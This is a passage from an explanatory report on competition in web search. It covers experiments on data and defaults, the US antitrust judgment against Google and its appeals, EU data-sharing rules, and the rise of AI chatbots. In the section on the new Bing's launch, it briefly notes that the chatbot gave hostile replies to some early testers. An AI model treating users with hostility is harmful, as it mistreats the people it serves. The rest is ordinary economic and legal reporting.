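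The experiment shows that having less data caused some of Cliqz's weakness on rare queries, but not how much. Google also has a much larger index, and a search engine cannot show a page it has never crawled. Cliqz could remove some of its own data for the experiment but could not add Google's, so Klein and colleagues leave open whether more data would have brought its results up to Google's level.

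Some of the gap also comes from queries for which Cliqz found nothing. It returned no results for 16 of the 493 queries with all its data and for 250 with only 1 percent, and the researchers counted each empty list as a rating of 1. Including only the queries for which Cliqz always found something shrinks the gap to Google on the rarest queries from 1.00 to 0.49. These queries are probably easier, so the smaller figure probably understates the gap.

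Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets, and cutting every count in proportion leaves out the random noise of a smaller sample. But rounding the reduced counts down makes the estimates higher. A page with a single recorded click loses it at every level below 100 percent, whereas randomly deleting half the records would remove the click from only about half of such pages. Single clicks are presumably common for rare queries, so rounding may account for part of the improvement between 50 and 100 percent.

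The German finance ministry funded the study. Jens Prüfer, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote both of the theoretical papers and had proposed data sharing years earlier. Two days after running the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

### Other evidence on learning from clicks

Several studies measure the same kind of learning by the click-through rate, the percentage of searches that lead to a click on a result. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, used the records of two large search engines. Popular queries had much higher click-through rates than rare ones, but popular queries may also be easier to answer. To account for this, the study followed thousands of queries that were new to the engines and went on to receive 1,000 to 2,000 clicks in a year.

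The click-through rate for these queries rose by about 2 percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks and rose fastest at the beginning. About 98 percent of the clicks went to pages the engine already knew, so the improvement came from ranking known pages better.

A difference of two points shouldn't be dismissed as small, according to He and colleagues. Both engines had click-through rates of around 70 percent on rare queries. If a newcomer could reach 60 percent without any click data (a figure they invented for illustration), competitors would differ only within a range of about ten points, and two or three points would be a substantial part of it. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in showing that scale matters.

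He and colleagues also found that many rare queries are different ways of asking for the same thing, which an engine can detect when they lead people to click on the same pages. A set of 1.1 billion rare queries contained only about a tenth as many distinct intentions. Linking queries in this way lets an engine use its data on a common query to answer a rare one, but an engine with few clicks finds fewer of these links.

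The amount of data a search engine has on each user matters as well as the number of searches. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used data from Yahoo and found that an engine learns more efficiently from many users when it also has more data on each of them. The paper concludes that studies which ignore this may underestimate the advantages of scale.

A technology company in China had an app that suggested ways to complete a query as people typed, and some of the suggestions came from the country's leading search engine. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) reports that, in a test with 2.3 million users, the company removed the search engine's suggestions for a random part of them for 108 days. These users clicked on suggestions 4.6 percent less often on average.

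The loss was 8 to 9 percent in the first three weeks and about 4 percent in the last few. Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company's own data, which built up and improved its suggestions. This suggests that borrowing from the leader had slowed the company's own learning. The damage to search itself was smaller. They estimate that a 4.6 percent drop in clicks on suggestions would reduce clicks on the top search result by less than 1 percent.

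### What happened when Google users tried Bing

A better search engine gains users only if people notice that it is better. Allcott and colleagues studied how people choose between Google and Bing in an experiment that began in March 2024. They recruited Americans with desktop or laptop computers through Prolific, an online survey company, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of this group used Google for most of their searches at the start.

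The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups. A control group received instructions about bookmarks, which had no effect on where they searched. An active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received help setting it. Only 1.2 percent of this group chose Bing, whereas many people should have left Google if it owed its position only to the trouble of changing a setting.

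The active-choice group had 149 Google users in the final analysis, so 1.2 percent is about two people. With a sample this small, the true rate could be 4 or 5 percent, but a large hidden demand for Bing is very unlikely. Among the few Bing users who had to choose, 14 percent moved to Google.

A third group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks. For $10, 58 percent of the Google users switched. After the payments stopped, this group also had to make an active choice, and 33 percent of those who had switched kept Bing.

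The people who accepted the money may have been those who minded Bing least, so we can't assume that a third of all Google users would stay after a trial. A fairer comparison includes those who turned the money down. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches among everyone offered a trial, compared with 2.5 percent in the active-choice group. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the trial probably caused most of the difference.

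When the researchers asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). The gap between their ratings of Bing's and Google's overall quality had also shrunk by about a third. Allcott and colleagues can't fully separate learning that Bing is good from growing accustomed to it, but both have much the same effect on Bing's market share.

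Bing users who tried Google were no more likely to choose it afterwards than Bing users who were only required to choose a search engine, which suggests they already knew what Google was like. The final analysis included only 65 Bing users, so this comparison is much less certain.

The researchers used the last group to test the effect of a default. They offered these Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81 percent accepted. Afterwards, the users could return to Google whenever they liked, but nobody asked them to choose again. Among those who had switched, Bing still had 66 percent of searches a week later. Its share fell to 60 percent by the end of the second week and to 46 percent by the end of the experiment.

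Two months after two days of payment, these people still did almost half of their searches on Bing. Of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred it, and another 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. So a default can keep people who would rather use another product, but it can also introduce people to one they turn out to like.

People differ in how much they care which search engine they use. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks was enough to give it 31 percent of searches, which means many Google users are close to indifferent. With a $25 offer, Google still kept about a quarter of searches.

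The experiment covers only Google and Bing on computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually strongly to a $10 offer. Microsoft supplied data for another part of the study but had no right to review the paper, according to the authors' article on ProMarket, a website about competition policy. Three of the five authors had previously worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth had done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded.

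### Separating preference, belief and inattention

To find out how much each cause contributes, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of choice to the results. In the model, some people never think about which search engine to use and keep the default forever. The rest compare the two engines according to their own tastes and what they believe about each engine's quality, and they change if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of switching. Bing's share among people whose default is Google is therefore

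(1 − φ) × S,

where φ is the fraction who never pay attention and S is the fraction of attentive people who would choose Bing.

The researchers estimate φ at 34 percent. They infer this mainly by comparing people who had to make a second choice after trying Bing with people who could leave it in place. More of the second group stayed with Bing, and the model attributes the difference to inattention. The estimated cost of changing the setting is less than one cent per two weeks, so Google is close to the truth when it says that competition is a click away, but about a third of people never consider switching.

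Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have needed to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks instead of Google. After two weeks of using Bing, the figure fell to $2.99. This small drop was enough to change the choice of many users who were nearly indifferent between the two.

The researchers used these estimates to simulate the American desktop market without some or all of the obstacles. The table shows Google's share in percent; Bing has the rest.

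| Situation | All users | Chrome users | Edge users |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 88.9 | 98.7 | 22.4 |
| Everyone pays attention and switches freely | 89.1 | 97.3 | 33.8 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7 | 88.2 | 22.4 |
| Both of these | 75.8 | 82.0 | 33.8 |

Bing's share rises from 11 to 24 percent when all the obstacles are removed. Attention alone does not raise it, because some Chrome users move to Bing but slightly more people leave Bing on Edge, Microsoft's browser, where it is the default. Correct beliefs alone lower Google's share by about nine percentage points, and attention and correct beliefs together lower it by thirteen.

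The combined effect is larger because most Google users have two reasons to stay. A Chrome user who has never reconsidered the default would usually keep Google even after reconsidering it, because they think Bing is worse than it is. Among Chrome users, 18 percent would choose Bing if they knew it well and paid attention. The share falls to about 12 percent if a third of them never reconsider the default, and to roughly 1 percent if the rest also underestimate Bing.

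Inattention mostly harms people who prefer Google. The researchers estimate that removing all the obstacles would be worth about $42 a year to the average user of Microsoft's Edge browser and 61 cents to the average Chrome user. Most of the gain would go to Edge users who strongly prefer Google and have never changed the default search engine.

Google would thus keep about three quarters of this market even without inattention or mistaken beliefs, which supports its claim that people use it because they prefer it. But the 76 percent figure is based on a choice between the two engines as they were in 2024, after Google had had more users and revenue than its rivals for two decades. The experiment can't show how good Bing would be if it had had those advantages instead.

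The ratings in the Cliqz study fit the finding that people underestimate Bing. German raters who did not know which engine they were judging put Bing only about 0.2 points below Google on a seven-point scale, whereas 61 percent of the Americans in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues said that Google was "a lot better". The difference is striking even though the two groups judged somewhat different things, since the raters saw plain lists of links and the Americans were also thinking of maps, weather boxes and everything else on the page.

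One of the treatments gives more direct evidence. For half of the people who received the $10 offer to use Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and people's ratings of Bing's links fell too. Allcott and colleagues compared these ratings with those from before the trial and found that Google users had expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as they were in reverse order.

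This is why the researchers call search an experience good. They argue that Google benefits from being the default mainly because people who start with Google never learn what Bing is like. Neeva's founders had made much the same complaint when they closed their search engine.

### How much would Google's data help Bing?

Allcott and colleagues also estimated what Bing would gain from Google's click-and-query data. They took 43,991 queries for which Bing had no record in the previous year and tracked them as people searched. They counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top, because people's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the results. For example, early searchers may want to read about a news event, while later ones only want to check its date.

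Each doubling of the number of past searches raised the probability of a click on the top result by about the same amount. From this relationship, the researchers calculated that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They consider this estimate more speculative than their other findings because it requires strong assumptions, above all that more data can affect clicks only by changing which results people see and in what order. The estimate also applies a relationship based on new queries to queries with far more searches.

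The estimate is in line with earlier ones. He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, and Allcott and colleagues' curve implies 1.5 points over the same range. Yet Klein and colleagues conclude that competition in search requires access to data, while Allcott and colleagues expect Google's data to make almost no difference to Bing's market share.

Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies which company would receive the data. If each doubling of data improves results by about the same amount, a company's disadvantage depends on how many doublings it is behind. Bing is only a few doublings behind Google, whereas an engine with a thousandth of Google's searches is ten behind. In the Cliqz study's ratings for the rarest queries, Bing already had enough data to come within 0.24 points of Google, while Cliqz was 1.00 behind.

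The studies also measure quality differently. Clicks on the top result are a narrow measure because they ignore the other results and miss people who find the answer without clicking. Klein and colleagues had people judge five results together and counted an empty page as a complete failure. Their measure therefore distinguishes bad results from no results. Empty pages are a serious problem for a very small engine but hardly ever for Bing.

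"Rare" means different things in the two studies. Klein and colleagues counted searches by users of one company's software in one country during one week, so a query that appeared once may have reached Google thousands of times. Allcott and colleagues found that 39 percent of Bing searches over a year were for queries searched fewer than 100 times in that year. The 74 percent in the Cliqz study therefore fairly describes the problem for a company of Cliqz's size, but the figure would be lower for a company with more users.

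Finally, Klein and colleagues measured only quality, whereas Allcott and colleagues also asked whether better results would attract users. The treatment that reversed Bing's results worsened them far more than Google's data could plausibly improve them, yet Bing's later market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. The trial also lasted only two weeks, and a search engine's reputation may take years to form.

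*The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) describes how search engines learn from use, so a default can strengthen the company that holds it by bringing it more searches to learn from. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model has a similar mechanism. But Allcott and colleagues estimate that this feedback is weak between Google and Bing. When they let each engine's quality respond to its share of searches, the effects of their simulated changes grew by only about 1 percent, far too little for the feedback alone to tip the market.

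The feedback between data and quality is probably much stronger for a newcomer, because it has so little data that more would improve its results a lot, and it fails on the rare queries that make up much of what people search for. Google's data could help it with those queries, but it would then have the same problem as Bing, since hardly anyone chooses a search engine they have never tried.

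## What have courts and regulators done about Google's position?

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US monopoly law, forbids companies to gain or keep one by shutting out rivals, but not by offering a better product. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google under this law in October 2020. They had to prove that Google had monopoly power and had protected it by unlawful means, but not how much of its market share came from quality, data or defaults.

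### The ruling of August 2024

Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Google on August 5, 2024. His later *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) summarises the ruling that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results.

Mehta counted only general search engines as competitors in search. Amazon and Booking.com also answer queries, but he left them out because they attract users through different business models. Google had about 90 percent of the market under that definition.

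Mehta treated Google's contracts with Apple and Mozilla as exclusive in practice because people overwhelmingly used the default search engine, even though the contracts did not forbid the two companies from promoting others. He found that Google's agreements closed off about half the market, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. Google's own figures are similar, with 28 percent of American queries coming through Safari and Firefox and 19 percent from Android devices.

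Mehta concluded that the agreements had denied rivals the searches they needed to improve, which kept the market from changing and discouraged other companies from building search engines. He required only that the contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. Proving that Google would have lost its dominance without them would have been much harder. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, Google keeps about three quarters of desktop searches even with every obstacle removed.

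Mehta found that Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from Safari searches if Apple made Bing the default. Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google, because many users would go back to Google on their own. Suppose Google pays Apple 2.2 cents per search and Bing earns three cents. If Apple gets nothing for searches that leave Bing, Microsoft's offer is better only if more than 73 percent of searches stay. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, Bing kept 66 percent a week after people had accepted money to make it their default. Google takes Apple's choice as proof of its search engine's quality, while its opponents see a market in which no rival can win a default at any price.

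### What the court ordered and what it refused

Judge Mehta chose the remedies on September 2, 2025 and entered the final judgment on December 5. Most of it took effect on February 3, 2026 and lasts six years.

| Measure | Did Mehta order it? |
|---|---|
| End to exclusive contracts | Yes, for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Gemini |
| One-year limit on default contracts | Yes |
| Sharing of the search index | Yes, once |
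| Sharing of user-interaction data | Yes, repeatedly |
| Syndication of results and text ads | Yes, for five years |
| Sharing of advertising data | No |
| Choice screens | No |
| Sale of Chrome | No |
| Ban on payments for defaults | No |

Google may no longer require phone makers to distribute its search engine or Gemini as a condition of getting another Google app. The user-interaction data include which links people click, how long they hover over a result and how quickly they return from a page. Mehta called such data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

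In syndication, Google supplies its results and ads to a rival, which shows them on its own site. Yahoo bought results from Google this way in 2000. Syndication is now meant to let a new search engine offer good results while it builds its own technology.

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive the data or the syndicated results. It must protect the data, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. It must also show each year that it still meets these conditions. The government considered this yearly requirement unnecessary red tape, but Mehta sided with Google, reasoning that audits might reveal misuse only after the damage was done.

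Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome because Google had not used the browser to impose the illegal restrictions. He also rejected a ban on payments to distributors because the ban would harm those companies, in some cases severely. Apple, Samsung and Mozilla all depend on the money to some degree. But he acknowledged that distributors would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay more than its rivals, and that this could leave the market as resistant to change as before.

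### How AI affected the remedies

Between the 2024 ruling and the hearings on remedies, AI chatbots became what Mehta called a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines. He therefore wanted the remedies both to help other search engines and to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

The court had to decide which AI products the judgment should cover. The government's proposed definition would have included even AI features in Gmail and Google Photos, while Google's might have covered little beyond Gemini and Google Assistant. Mehta settled on products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics using publicly available information. That definition clearly covers ChatGPT but not a photo-editing tool.

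AI companies can also qualify for Google's data and syndicated results. Mehta said OpenAI, like Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, should have no trouble renewing its qualified status.

The rise of AI rivals also made the judge more willing to leave Google's payments alone, since he hoped the new products would bring the competition that search had lacked. That reasoning is debatable, because an AI company with a product people want may still need a place on phones and in browsers, and Google can pay to place Gemini there as well as its search engine.

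### The appeals

Google filed its notice of appeal on January 16, 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the data sharing and syndication while the case continued. The Justice Department and the states filed their own notices on February 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Mehta denied Google's request as premature because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the identity of the competitors were far from settled.

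In its brief of May 22, Google accepts most of Mehta's factual findings but disputes his legal reasoning. According to PPC Land, Google's central argument is that a court must first decide whether a company's conduct was exclusionary, and only then whether that conduct helped to maintain a monopoly. Google contends that Mehta used the test for the second question to answer the first. If a monopolist halves its price, for example, the lower price helps it to keep its customers, but nobody would call the price cut illegal.

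The main question is whether Google's payments to Apple are comparable to a price cut. A price cut directly benefits customers who have chosen the product, whereas Google's payments go to Apple, and most of Apple's customers never choose a search engine. But Apple does choose one, and it has its own reasons to want one that its customers like.

Google also objects that Mehta never measured how much the contracts had contributed to its position, so he couldn't know whether the remedies were proportionate. It points out that it already had roughly 80 percent of American queries in 2009, before any of the conduct at issue. But Mehta found that the contracts preserved the monopoly, not that they created it, so their effect depends on how far Google's share would have fallen without them.

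Google also argues that the court had no basis for helping AI companies, because their products did not exist during the conduct at issue and their market is highly competitive.

The government and the states want the appeals court to uphold the finding against Google but overturn the decision not to ban its payments for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the Justice Department argues that Mehta never determined whether competition could recover without a payment ban, and that he put other concerns ahead of effective relief. The states warn that without a ban, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

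In August, Alissa Cooper, Amelia Fletcher, Fiona Scott Morton and five others proposed a compromise in their *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026). They argue that it makes no practical difference whether Google signs exclusive contracts or outbids everyone for every default. Under their proposed rule, "Pay for Half", Google could pay for default placement on only a fraction of devices, and rivals would compete for the rest.

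In the two-browser example from Scott Morton's earlier paper with Dinielli, the large engine won both browsers by paying slightly more than $450 million for each. If "Pay for Half" limited it to paying for one, the small engine could win the other and raise its revenue from three cents per search to four. But the small engine would have little reason to pay close to $450 million unless other rivals were also bidding, so the browser's maker could still lose a lot of money. "Pay for Half" would reduce the harm that worried Mehta but not remove it.

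The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on October 21. Both sides had asked the court to prioritize the case and hear arguments as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The judgment stayed in force during the appeals because the request for a pause was denied, but rivals have to wait for its most important parts. A Technical Committee of experts is helping to work out the details of data sharing and syndication. In 2026 the parties disagreed about how to settle matters such as the frequency of data releases, the limits on syndication and the certification of competitors. Google has complained to Mehta that the enforcers' proposals go beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Delay matters more than usual because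 the judgment lasts only six years.

### Choice screens and search data in Europe

The European Union has relied more on regulation. In 2018 the European Commission, its executive body, fined Google for its contracts with makers of Android phones. The EU's highest court confirmed a fine of 4.125 billion euros on July 2, 2026, PPC Land reports.

After the 2018 decision, Google introduced in Europe a choice screen that asks people to pick a search engine when they set up a new Android phone. From 2020, rivals had to bid for places on the screen, which favoured engines that earned the most per user over those that people liked best. Google made the places free in 2021. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that has applied to Google since March 2024, requires choice screens for search engines and browsers.

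Article 6(11) of the same law requires Google to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising users' personal data. Google began selling a data set in March 2024, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports no meaningful uptake.

The main reason was how Google protected privacy. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). This removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries. The experiment with Cliqz found that a small engine gains most from data on rare queries, so Google was leaving out the data most useful to such an engine. The data were also four and a half months old on average and identified users' locations only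 by country.

On July 16, 2026, the Commission adopted a binding decision on what Google must share. The new method for deciding which search queries to delete is based on how rare the words are, whereas Google's was based on how many people typed the whole query. For example, perhaps only one person has ever searched for "how to fix a slate roof after spring hail", but all of those words are common. Google's method would have deleted that query, but the new one may keep it.

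Google must remove usernames, exact times and anything else that would link one person's searches together. It must also delete unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names or street addresses. Every user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and device type. Recipients may not try to identify anyone, and independent auditors will check on them every year.

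Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objects that the decision would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies "without adequate anonymization", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Privacy and competition do conflict here, because rare queries are the most useful to a small search engine and often reveal the most about the person who typed them.

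Under the decision, AI assistants, which Google had excluded, may receive the data if they offer search. They may use it to interpret queries better, decide which pages to index and find recent information for their answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

Recipients will pay roughly what the sharing costs Google, plus a reasonable return on the capital it requires. Very large companies may have to pay more. Each recipient can get the data for up to five years, at least seven days after each search. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than 50 million euros. These rules keep out companies that only want the data, but also exclude new search engines that need the data to attract their first users.

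A second decision on the same day concerns Android, which 60 percent of phone users in the EU have. Google must let people start rival AI assistants by voice and use them to do things in other apps, such as booking a taxi. The changes should reach users from July 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A week later, the Commission found in a separate case that Google Search unlawfully favours Google's own services, such as its shopping and flight comparisons.

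An EU order requires Google to start sharing search data in January 2027. Google challenged the order in the EU's courts on September 29, 2026 and asked them to suspend it while the case is pending, as The News International (2026) reports in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*.

### How much would these remedies change?

Allcott and colleagues used the model from their experiment to simulate several remedies in the American desktop market.

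| Remedy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Choice screen | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points |
| Bing as the default for everyone | Bing gains 39 points, but the average consumer loses the equivalent of $73 a year |
| Choice screen after a period with Bing as the default | Google loses 15 points |
| Google's click-and-query data for Bing | Almost none |

A choice screen does little because it doesn't change people's low opinion of Bing. Making Bing the default for everyone would raise its share from 11 percent to about 50 percent. About 34 percent of people never reconsider a default, so they would all stay with Bing. Of the other 66 percent, about 24 percent would prefer Bing once they knew it, which adds another 16 points.

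The same calculation gives a rough idea of what a rule like "Pay for Half" might do. If Bing became the default for a random half of these users, its share would rise to about 30 percent, and consumers would lose about half as much. Most of that loss would presumably fall on people who prefer Google but never change the setting back. The estimate leaves out any improvement in both engines from stronger competition, which is the main hope behind such a rule.

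The delayed choice screen avoids much of the harm because it lets people try Bing and then easily switch away. Neither the American judgment nor the European rules include one. Introducing one would be awkward because a regulator would first have to give people a search engine that most of them do not want.

Evidence from past interventions also suggests that choice screens work only under certain conditions. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared what happened after authorities in Europe, Russia and Turkey acted against Google's default agreements on Android. Google lost very little of its share in Europe and much more in Russia and Turkey. Russia already had Yandex, a strong and well-known search engine, while most Europeans had no comparable alternative in mind when they saw the choice screen. In 2026, six years after the screen first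 appeared on Android phones, the European Commission still put Google's European share above 90 percent.

Supporters of data sharing respond to the estimate that it would change almost nothing by arguing that a smaller engine would gain more than Bing and that the simulation considered data sharing alone. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that data and syndication can work together, with syndicated results helping rivals in the short term and shared data helping them build their own technology over several years. For this to happen, the data must be recent, the price must reflect costs, and competitors must be free to combine the parts they need.

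Some supporters doubt that the American judgment meets these conditions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, argues that Mehta weakened the government's proposals so much that they may not work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's, but Google has to disclose information about it only once, even though the web keeps changing.

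Cooper and the other economists also want to limit payments for defaults, since a new search engine with good data would still need users. An AI assistant that already has many users does not have this problem. If Google's records helped it find better sources, its users would get better answers without having to switch.

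## What happened when Microsoft and OpenAI challenged Google with chatbots?

AI assistants gained users without help from any court. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ten weeks later Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Google could have released a chatbot first, since its own researchers had published the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and it had chatbots that it hadn't released.

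### Why a dominant firm may wait

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a newcomer. The monopolist already profits from the old product, so it gains only the difference between the new profit and the old one, while the newcomer gains all of the new profit. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own business.

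The effect is stronger when the new product earns less than the old one, as AI answers seemed likely to do. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. A page with one written answer also has less room for ads than a page of links.

Suppose a search engine makes a profit of five cents when it answers a search with links and two cents when it answers with AI (both numbers are invented). Google handles about 90 of every 100 searches and Bing about 3. Switching entirely to AI answers would cost Google $2.70 on those searches and Bing nine cents. Bing could make up its loss by winning five of Google's searches, but Google has only about 10 left to win.

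Waiting also loses Google money if people leave for rivals with AI answers. If Google earns five cents per search with links and two cents with AI answers, and switching would keep every user, then a complete switch earns more only if Google would otherwise lose over 60 percent of its searches. But Google could use AI answers for only some searches. A question about history carries few ads, so answering it with AI costs Google little more than the computing.

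Arrow's comparison also assumes that the old product stays profitable if the monopolist does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may have a stronger incentive than a rival to develop an invention if the rival would otherwise introduce it, because competition would reduce the total profit in the market. The replacement effect therefore explains Google's caution before ChatGPT better than its behaviour afterwards.

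Clayton Christensen gave a different explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), based largely on the history of disk drives. The leading manufacturers sold large drives to makers of big computers, who wanted more capacity. Newcomers sold smaller drives that held too little for those customers but suited a new kind of small computer. The leaders neglected small drives because their best customers didn't want them and the profits were low. The small drives then improved until the makers of big computers wanted them too.

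ChatGPT fits much of this pattern. In *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, Smith (2026) reports that Fox, who runs Google's search business, was surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was, and that people embraced it anyway. By the standards Google had used for two decades, a chatbot was a worse product. But Christensen's newcomers usually sold something cheaper, whereas AI answers cost more than links. Fox still doesn't think Google should have released its own chatbot sooner.

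### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, 2023, a few weeks after announcing a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a "new day in search", according to Marketplace (2025). Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

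Nadella understood the replacement effect very well. He told the Financial Times that profit margins in search would fall permanently, and that any profit Microsoft made in search was extra, while Google had to defend all of its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point more rudely. He said that if he were sitting on a "lethargic search monopoly" and facing a real challenge to the way it made money, he "would not feel great about that" (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google*).

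Google had reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. Bard made a factual mistake in its first public demonstration, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, by Taylor's account. The new Bing also had problems, including hostile replies to some early testers. Google opened Bard to the public in March, but on a separate website, and Google's main search page still showed links.

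Microsoft said in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, and that about a third of those testing its chatbot were new to Bing. But Bing's share of the search market hardly moved. StatCounter put it at about 3 percent worldwide when the chatbot launched and about 3.4 percent at the end of 2023. It has averaged 4.85 percent in 2026, perhaps partly because web traffic has shifted toward desktop computers. Even if the chatbot caused the whole gain since 2023, that gain would be worth less than $4 billion a year by Microsoft's estimate.

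### Why Bing gained so little

Part of the explanation could be that StatCounter misses people who read Bing's AI answer and don't click on anything. But Nadella put Bing's share at about 3 percent when he testified at Google's antitrust trial in late 2023, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge. He had good reason to mention any success that StatCounter had missed, although a low figure arguably helped the government's case, which he was there to support.

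For about fifteen months, Bing's main page offered an AI feature that Google's did not. Google tested AI answers in search with volunteers from May 2023, but didn't show them to American users in general until May 2024. For the first year, at least, these dates don't support the explanation that Google copied the feature before Bing could benefit from it.

Microsoft made Bing's chatbot harder to access than it needed to be. There was a waiting list until May 2023, and for some months people had to use Microsoft's browser, Edge. These restrictions probably kept some curious people from trying the chatbot early on. But Bing's market share didn't jump once they ended, so they can't be the main reason it didn't gain more.

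The chatbot may also not have been good enough. It made mistakes, but so did ChatGPT, which used much the same technology and was growing quickly at the time.

The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives the best evidence, although they didn't design it to test the chatbot. When it began in March 2024, the new Bing had been out for more than a year, but hardly any Google users picked Bing when they had to choose. The publicity had evidently not changed most people's opinion. Yet a third of those who accepted money to try Bing kept it afterwards. A plausible explanation is that Bing had improved and most Google users never found out. A better product doesn't win many customers if they have to leave a familiar one to discover it, and Google users were especially unlikely to come across Bing on phones, where it had less than 1 percent of searches.

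The experiment didn't test Bing's chatbot separately from its ordinary search results, so it can't show how many people would have switched for the chatbot alone.

### How ChatGPT became a rival

ChatGPT had even fewer of the usual advantages. It wasn't the default on any phone or browser, and OpenAI had no search engine when ChatGPT launched. But people could start using it without giving up anything. They asked it to do things they hadn't been doing on Google, such as draft letters, explain homework and fix computer programs. They could use both services, which economists call multi-homing, with almost no added expense or effort, and they didn't have to change a setting or believe that Google was worse.

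OpenAI added search after people had formed this habit. ChatGPT Search opened to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to all free users with an account on December 16, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025. Users could click a globe icon to search the web, but ChatGPT also searched automatically when a question seemed to need current information, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new search engine sets off sparks of change*. Someone who had come for help with a letter could therefore end up searching the web without choosing a search engine.

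Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, says in an interview quoted by Schwartz that over the past year people have "grown into all these other topics", such as looking up people and places or asking about finance and health. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users. In August 2026, the European Commission decided that ChatGPT is a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms.

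The startup Perplexity launched about a week after ChatGPT and built an AI search engine from the start, so it is closer to a direct replacement for Google than ChatGPT is. Fortune reported that Perplexity handled close to a billion queries a month at a time when ChatGPT had 780 million weekly users. Google handles more than 400 billion queries a month. Perplexity also had less money and far less publicity, which makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that good AI answers to searches were not enough to draw many people away from Google.

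Microsoft may still profit from ChatGPT's success. 凤凰网 reports that The Verge thinks ChatGPT's search probably relies on Bing for a large part of its results, alongside OpenAI's own index. If so, more people may now read answers based on Bing's index than visit Bing.

### What "a fifth of Google" means

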